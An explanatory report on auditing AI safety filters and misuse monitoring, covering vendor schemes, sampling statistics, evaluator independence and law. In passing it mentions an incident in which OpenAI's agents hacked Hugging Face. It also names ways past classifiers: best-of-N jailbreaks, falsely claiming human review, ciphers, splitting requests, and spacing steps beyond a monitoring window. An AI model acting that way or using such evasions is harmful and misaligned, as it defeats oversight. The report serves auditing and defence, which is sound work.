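Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt devised the Ladder mechanism in 2015 for the same problem in machine-learning competitions, where contestants can submit many entries against one hidden test set. The organiser reports a new score only if an entry beats the previous best by more than a set step, and rounds it to a multiple of that step. Otherwise, the organiser repeats the previous best.

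For a filter that misses 20 of 400 sealed cases, or 5%, a step of one percentage point equals four cases. If the next version misses 17, the engineers hear only that the best score is still 5%. If a later version misses 13, or 3.25%, they hear 3%. Because each new score must be at least a point lower than the last, the reported rate can change at most four times in all, however many versions they submit. The engineers therefore can't tell which small changes caught one more case.

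The Ladder can still report an improvement that is due to luck. With 400 cases, the standard error of a 5% miss rate is about 1.1 points, so if a dozen versions are no better than the first, one could still easily beat its score by more than a point. The auditor can reduce this risk with a larger step or more cases, and should keep a second sealed set for the final figure. Vague results also make it harder for engineers to find out what to fix, but they can do their daily work on older test cases that the auditor has already released to them.

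### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Some large customers already receive data from a vendor's automatic monitoring because of a dispute over the 30-day data retention that Anthropic introduced for its most capable models in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, retention helps to detect attacks such as best-of-N jailbreaking, in which the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations, but a small set of approved reviewers can see those that its systems flag.

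Many banks, hospitals and law firms couldn't accept those terms. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic announced a scheme for them, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The data can stay in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automatic systems search a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. They send any flags to the customer, whose staff interpret them.

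The scheme has since entered public beta. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on November 23 that enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Two days later, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) listed the beta as available on Anthropic's own platform and on Amazon's and Google's services, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company rather than Anthropic runs the monitoring.

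Each flag arrives as a "Safety Case", which the customer can fetch from its storage or through an API. The case contains no prompts or responses, so the customer's reviewers have to find the conversation in their own records. Suppose the security company receives 40 cases in a month, confirms 4 and dismisses 36. The estimated share of flags that are wrong is 90%, with a 95% interval from 77% to 96%. Few vendors let customers check their monitoring this directly.

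The company can't use that 90% to assess its 200 blocks. The monitoring is separate from the filter that decides each request as it arrives. It looks for patterns across requests, and Anthropic doesn't describe the cases as a record of the filter's blocks. The company still has to find its blocks in the API responses and label them itself.

The flags can help identify the filter's misses, since the monitoring works as a second detector. If 3 of the 4 confirmed cases involve requests that the filter let through, harmful activity got past it at least three times. Whether those count as misses depends on whether the customer counts requests or whole tasks, since an attacker may have split one job into harmless-looking steps. The customer also can't tell how much both systems missed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points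 out that Anthropic hasn't disclosed the length of the monitoring window. If it were seven days, an attacker who took one step every eight days would never have two steps in the same window.

Anthropic may learn less about its errors under this scheme. Neither its staff nor the cloud companies' staff can read the conversations, and Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't use the data to train classifiers. If a bank finds that 36 of 40 flags were wrong, Anthropic benefits only if the bank tells it. Customers could solve this by reporting each month how many cases they confirmed and how many they dismissed in each category. Anthropic could pool these counts without seeing any text. Under its existing zero-retention agreements, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it could give those customers weekly totals of their blocks even without the text.

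Joining the scheme can also interrupt a deployer's own measurements. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that the batch service does not accept new batches under the scheme. A deployer that sends a fixed set of harmless prompts through that service every month would have to switch to single requests. It should run the set both ways before joining, so that it doesn't mistake an effect of the switch for a change in the filter. A customer that manages its own encryption key also loses structured outputs, a feature that forces answers into a fixed format, on the models concerned. This would affect a deployer that uses one of those models to label its log.

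### OpenAI's counterpart

OpenAI had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, on August 19. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its earlier safeguards for customers with zero data retention judged each interaction separately, and the new system also looks for patterns across interactions. OpenAI staff can't read the underlying content. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* that the company was testing the system with early customers and planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September.

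DeepLearning.AI's *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* judges such schemes by whether customers know where and for how long a vendor stores their data, and what the vendor does with it. Anyone measuring errors also needs to know who receives the flags. Anthropic sends them to the customer, who can check them against the conversations. OpenAI's system sends a narrowly defined safety signal to OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

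OpenAI can therefore count signals across all these customers, but its staff can't read the text to find out how many were mistaken. Customers could check the signals, but only if OpenAI passed them on. If OpenAI gave each customer a copy of that customer's signals and collected the verdicts as totals, it could calculate the share of signals that were mistaken across the whole system without its staff seeing any conversations.

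### Verified professionals

Some vendors already verify professionals before giving them wider access to their models. Anthropic does this for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and OpenAI does it through Trusted Access for Cyber. A vendor with such a programme could use the same check to decide who gets the richer data (stage data, margin totals and previews).

OpenAI's programme also shows how narrowly a vendor can grant access. According to OpenAI, approval for the first level, Daybreak Blue, covers only a particular person or service, project, model and product. Daybreak Red, which gives access to specialist models, needs a separate approval. For GPT-6 Cyber, customers must also list the network addresses they will use. If access to telemetry had the same limits, someone who stole a key from one of an approved customer's other projects would get no more than an ordinary customer, and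 a key stolen from the approved project would work only from the approved customer's own network.

Verification reduces the number of attackers who get the data, but attackers can make up a larger share of verified accounts than of all accounts. Suppose 100 of a vendor's 100,000 accounts belong to attackers. All 100 apply for verification because they want the extra signals, along with 1,000 honest security professionals. The check rejects 95% of the attackers and 20% of the professionals, so 5 attackers and 800 professionals pass. About 1 in 160 verified accounts then belongs to an attacker, compared with 1 in 1,000 of all accounts.

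The vendor is still much better off than if it had sent the signals to all 100. But it should keep watching verified accounts for probing rather than assume they are trustworthy. It can respond more firmly to probing by these accounts, because it knows whose access to withdraw, and verified status is harder to replace than an ordinary account.

A vendor can't use data from verified customers to estimate the error rate for everyone else. If it loosens the filter for verified customers, their wrongful blocks will fall, but unverified customers will still face the old filter. Suppose 50 of 100 blocks are wrongful for verified customers (50%), and 450 of 590 for everyone else (76%). A vendor that published only the 50% figure, because verified customers had labelled their blocks most carefully, would make its filter look much better than it was for most people.

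### Whether richer data favours large customers

Small deployers have reason to object to this. Anthropic developed its scheme with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system and a quarter of the Fortune 100. Help Net Security calls them "a self-selected group of large buyers". Customers have to apply, and the application page, Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, says that filling in the form doesn't guarantee access.

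Anthropic charges nothing for the scheme, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and has to review the flags itself. Reviewing 40 cases a month at half an hour each would take 20 hours. A bank's security team would barely notice, but a two-person startup would lose half a week of one person's time. Under Anthropic's standard terms, flagged conversations go to Anthropic's own reviewers, so a startup on those terms may never hear about a flag that a bank in the scheme would receive directly.

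Verification can have the same bias. A freelancer or student may lack the contracts and references that an established security firm can produce. When OpenAI launched Trusted Access, it also offered $10 million in API credits for defensive work, but it sought teams with "a proven track record", which favors known researchers over equally good unknown ones.

There are good security reasons for some of this inequality. A vendor can hold a bank to a contract, but it can do little to an anonymous account that misuses a severity rating. To give everyone the same data, the vendor would have to either share the ratings with attackers or withhold them from hospitals and banks, and neither would help a small deployer much.

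Vendors can keep the disadvantage to unverified customers small by giving every customer the basic fields. If a startup can see whether each request was blocked, along with the category, serving model, request ID and filter version, it can calculate its block rate, label its wrongful blocks and find out whether a filter update caused a jump in that rate. Vendors should therefore never require verification for any of these fields, even if most of their revenue comes from customers who would pass.

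Identification should also be easy. A university, a professional body or a hospital network could vouch for its members, so that a freelance penetration tester wouldn't need a legal department to apply. The vendor should publish what share of applications it accepts and how long decisions take, by size of customer. If it approved 90% of large companies in a week and 40% of small ones in two months, applicants could see the bias and press for change.

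Minimum counts need a similar adjustment. If the vendor releases a margin total only when a customer has at least 10 blocks in a week, the security company will get a total every week, but a small laboratory with 3 blocks a week will never get one. The laboratory has about 12 blocks over four weeks, so the vendor can give it a monthly total instead.

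## Having an outside auditor test the filter

A vendor usually chooses its own auditors, even when it gives them scores and samples of its traffic, and it may have a say in what they publish. Readers learn more from an outside audit than from the vendor's own figures only if the vendor can't influence the result.

### Agreeing the plan before anyone sees data

The auditor first saves a dated copy of the written policy and records which version of the filter the audit covers. Suppose the vendor retrained its filter halfway through the hypothetical month, and wrongful blocks fell from 400 in the first half to 100 in the second. The auditor would report 500 wrongful blocks for the month, or 0.05% of allowed requests, even though the old filter's rate was 0.08% and the new one's was 0.02%.

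To rule out a change to the filter during the audit, the vendor can supply a hash of the filter's weights and settings on the first and last day. The auditor also sends the same harmless prompts on both days. If the hashes match but the filter blocks many more of these prompts on the last day, the vendor may have hashed a file that it wasn't running.

Next, the two sides agree on the questions and sample sizes, and publish them with a date. To estimate the wrongful share of N blocks to within a margin E, the auditor needs about

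n = n₀ ÷ [1 + (n₀ − 1) ÷ N], where n₀ = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ E²

and p is the expected share. An auditor with no idea of p should use 50%, which gives the largest sample. For 690 blocks and a margin of five percentage points, n₀ is 384 and n is 247.

Without a fixed sample size, an auditor can keep labelling until the result looks good. An auditor who tests once whether a new filter differs from the old one has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Testing five times as the labels come in, and stopping at the first significant result, raises that chance to about 14%. Readers can spot this if the number of labels in the report differs from the number in the plan.

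The plan should also name the topics to test. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) studied classifiers that read a model's activations, and found that a low false-blocking rate on one benchmark did not carry over to harmless requests on the same topics as harmful ones. A vendor can get a low rate without falsifying any results by steering the audit towards easy topics.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

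The auditor should draw the sample. The vendor first hands over a list of the month's request IDs and decisions, and the auditor then chooses the seed, the number that starts a random-number generator. The vendor can't know in advance which cases will be selected, so it can't remove just the ones that would make the filter look bad.

The vendor could still leave blocks off the list. Deployers can expose this because their own logs contain request IDs. If the vendor left out 5% of its blocks, spread evenly across customers, and deployers sent the auditor the IDs of 100 blocked requests, the chance that at least one would be missing from the list is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%. The auditor can also use deployers' logs to check whether the vendor listed a blocked request as passed.

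Even honest researchers can choose test cases that leave out a filter's errors. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a study of attacks that make a filter flag ordinary images. The researchers used only images the filter had already rated safe, and replaced any prompt that caused a false positive. They then reported a false positive rate of 0.0–0.4% on unaltered images. This selection suited their purpose, but the resulting figure doesn't measure how often the filter wrongly blocks people.

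An auditor may not need access to a classifier's internals to estimate its error rates. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the information they received. More queries and a larger auditing network helped more than access to the classifier's internals when the task was to estimate the gap between its average predictions for two groups of people. But access to the internals was decisive for detecting when a developer had swapped the classifier's real response for its response to a different input.

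Estimating the rate of wrongful blocks resembles the first task, so an auditor who has to bargain should probably ask for more logged requests before the classifier's weights. Deployers' logs offer an easier way to check for swapped decisions. Goyal and colleagues used small, purpose-built classifiers for both tasks, so the relative value of logged requests and weights could differ for a real safety filter.

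Reviewers then label the cases without seeing the filter's decisions. To check whether the decisions have leaked, the auditor can show reviewers 60 pairs of requests that should be allowed, each pair on the same topic, and ask which of the two the filter blocked. Reviewers who guess would get 40 or more right less than 1% of the time. A score that high suggests a leak, such as a cut-off answer, although reviewers may have learned what wording the filter tends to block.

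### Testing the filter that customers use

Many outside evaluations test a version of the system that customers can't buy. OpenAI (2026) notes that some cyber evaluations use intentionally lowered safeguards to measure the model's underlying capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models with some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report*. These tests are sensible for measuring what a model can do, but they can't measure how often the public filter makes mistakes.

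The auditor therefore needs an account with the ordinary settings. The vendor might still treat that account differently, perhaps because staff exempted it from automatic suspension so that the test could run. Comparing the account with ordinary ones would reveal this. Suppose the auditor and several cooperating deployers send the same 300 harmless prompts, and the filter blocks 20 of them only on the deployers' accounts and 4 only on the auditor's. McNemar's test gives (16 − 1)² ÷ 24 = 9.4, well above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level. The auditor's false-positive rate would be too low to publish as the customers' rate.

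### What the vendor can change in the report

The vendor should see a draft, because it may know things the auditor doesn't. If the vendor can show that a block marked as wrongful was on an account with stolen credentials, the auditor should correct the label that takes context into account. But if the vendor replies that it chose the block as part of its safety margin, it is disputing the finding, and the label should stay.

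METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. They had seven agreed questions to answer, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were out of scope.

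OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, except the scope and terms of the work. It also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. They admit they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and say this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and few auditors are this frank, but readers can't tell what the first draft looked like.

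A public log of every change the vendor requested, with the auditor's answer to each, would fix much of this. If the vendor objects that the log reveals secrets, the auditor can record the request in general terms, such as "remove the size of the classifier."

The final report should give each rate with its counts and interval, but withhold the text of requests that got past the filter. According to UK AISI's summary, the Canadian AI Safety Institute calls this "selective disclosure", meaning that evaluators explain their aims and methods but withhold hazardous datasets and details of jailbreaks. A vendor could abuse this by calling an embarrassing result hazardous, so the auditor should always publish the totals, even when withholding examples. For instance, the report could state that there were 10 confirmed misses, 6 about malware and 4 about toxins.

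### Who tests filters now

Government institutes have had the deepest access any vendor has described. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that both institutes tested several versions of the company's filter on models such as Claude Opus 4 before release. The institutes received prototypes, models with and without safeguards, information about the filter's design, the detailed content policy, and live classifier scores.

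The testers found that an attacker could get past an early classifier by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content. They also disguised harmful requests with ciphers or split them into harmless-looking pieces. One jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure the whole system instead of fixing a single flaw. In its account, Anthropic lists only bypasses and gives no rate of wrongful blocks. It also doesn't mention samples of customer traffic, which the testers would have needed to estimate that rate.

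Anthropic promised in June 2026 to give the US government early access to safeguards as well as models, and to share new safeguards for testing after significant jailbreaks. But customers may never see the results. The US centre for AI safety, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has no permanent leader, and its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the centre was recently asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear political influence.

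OpenAI also works with both institutes. Its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits them with improvements to OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Private firms do similar work under contract, as Trajectory Labs and Gray Swan did for Fable 5.1. In September 2026 Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, which means Faculty's staff work inside Anthropic.

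Bug-reporting programmes reach more people but are just as one-sided. Anthropic invites reports of Fable 5 jailbreaks through its HackerOne programme. OpenAI offered $25,000 in 2025 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak of GPT-5's biology safeguards. Neither programme takes reports of wrongful blocks, so a chemistry teacher with forty wrongly blocked worksheets could not submit them. A vendor could easily pay for well-documented clusters of wrongful blocks too, and these reports would be much safer to handle than working attacks.

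Most outside measurements of wrongful blocks on Fable came from people with ordinary accounts, such as the tester who used 120 exam questions and the benchmark companies. They could publish what they liked, but they had no access to the vendor's logs.

### Payment, secrecy and legal risk

METR took no fee from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 in free API credits. Anthropic pays Faculty, although *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) links to a report that Anthropic itself said this isn't how it should work. An evaluator that wants more contracts has a reason to judge leniently, and free credits can create a weaker form of the same incentive.

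The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests that AI companies pay into a common fund, starting with the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association. Pooling the money would make evaluators less dependent on any one company, but they would still depend on the companies as a group if the industry association also chose them.

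A filter audit can cost far less than $400,000. If two reviewers each spend five minutes on each of 250 blocks and 1,000 suspected misses, the review takes about 208 hours, or a little over five weeks of one person's full-time work. Securing the data will probably cost more than the reviewers' time.

Confidentiality is harder to settle than payment. Anthropic's chief executive said in September that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed. But until at least October 5 both companies sought strict control over publication, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that embedded evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal would bar evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, which would also prevent them from comparing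 two vendors' filters.

Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it doesn't seek to approve whole reports and lets evaluators disclose when it has made large cuts. In a filter audit, a vendor can reasonably ask to remove thresholds, the classifier's design and successful attacks, but it has no comparable reason to remove an error rate.

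Independent testers without a contract risk losing their accounts or being sued if they send forbidden requests. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal computer-crime law, but that policy doesn't bind vendors. Testers should get written permission in which the vendor specifies the accounts, dates, topics and number of requests, and promises not to suspend or sue them if they stay within those limits.

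The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models commits signatories with the most capable models not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test for systemic risks and follow certain rules. It doesn't clearly cover an auditor who only counts wrongful blocks. That auditor runs less risk of retaliation because harmless prompts don't ask for anything forbidden, although thousands of them close to the boundary could look like probing for weaknesses.

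### What the law requires

No law in the table requires a vendor to publish the false positive rate of the filter on its API.

| Law or code | When it applies | Does it reach the false positive rate? |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 37 | Since 2023 for the first designated platforms | Yes, for a designated platform's own moderation |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13, 15 and 26 | From December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products | Only indirectly, through the accuracy of a high-risk system |
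| EU AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XII | Since August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 | Not by name |
| EU code of practice | Since 2025, for companies that sign | Not by name, but deployers can ask |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 1, 2026 | No |

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires the audit closest to the one described above. Very large platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit each year and give the auditor access to their data and premises. The fee can't depend on the result. The audit covers the company's reporting duties, so it can test the error rates that Article 15 requires the company to report, but it doesn't cover deployers' API traffic.

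The AI Act's accuracy rules cover high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A business that builds a hiring tool on Claude is a "provider" under the Act, and an employer that uses the tool is a "deployer." Articles 13 and 15 require the provider to state the tool's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Article 26 requires the employer to monitor the tool and keep its logs for at least six months.

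Suppose a biology filter blocks the CVs of applicants who have worked with toxins. Those blocks make the hiring tool less accurate, so its builder ought to count them. But the EU's AI Act doesn't set a formula for accuracy, and a builder could measure it only on the CVs that the filter let through. Technical standards might specify how to measure it, but they are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management, and says the rest are still in development. The delay is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules.

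Article 53 requires the model vendor to give businesses that build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The minimum listed in Annex XII includes the acceptable use policy, the input and output formats and the means of integration, but not a filter's error rate. If a filter blocks 3% of a deployer's requests, the deployer can argue that this is a limitation it needs to know about. The vendor could answer that the filter is separate from the model.

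The code of practice makes that argument easier to raise. Its signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, agree to answer deployers' requests for further information they need to integrate the model, normally within 14 days. The code's safety chapter covers whether safeguards stop serious misuse, so it deals far more with misses than with wrongful blocks. Following the code also doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act, because only official standards can create one.

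SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and, when they release a new frontier model, to disclose how much they used outside evaluators. They must also report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues point out that the law defines these narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. A filter that blocked biology students, even in large numbers, would not qualify. The law's whistleblower protections cover certain employees but not outside testers. More demanding rules may follow, since California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

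### Terms a deployer can put in its contract

Until the law goes further, deployers have to negotiate notice of filter changes in their contracts. A deployer could ask for a clause requiring 14 days' notice of planned changes, and notice within two days of an urgent repair. The clause should cover changes to the threshold as well as retraining, because either can double the number of blocks overnight. It should also let the deployer end the contract without a penalty if blocks on an agreed set of harmless prompts rise significantly after a change.

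The contract can require the vendor to answer a dispute within one working day when a restriction has stopped the whole product, and within ten working days for a single block. Each answer should include a reason code. If the vendor misses the deadline, it should refund the charge or give a credit. Counting the block as wrongful by default would penalize late answers but distort the error rate, as default rulings do for social media platforms.

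The right to test and publish needs the most careful wording. The deployer could agree to use a registered account, send only harmless prompts and stay under a daily limit. It should give the vendor the prompts only after the test. The vendor gets ten working days to correct facts. For up to 90 days, it can also withhold details that would help attackers, but it can't block publication of the error rates.

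A small deployer may have to accept the vendor's standard terms. It could still ask through a trade association, or make an information request if the vendor has signed the EU code. A deployer that buys Claude through Amazon or Google should also check which company is bound by these promises, because the cloud company that bills it doesn't train Anthropic's classifier.
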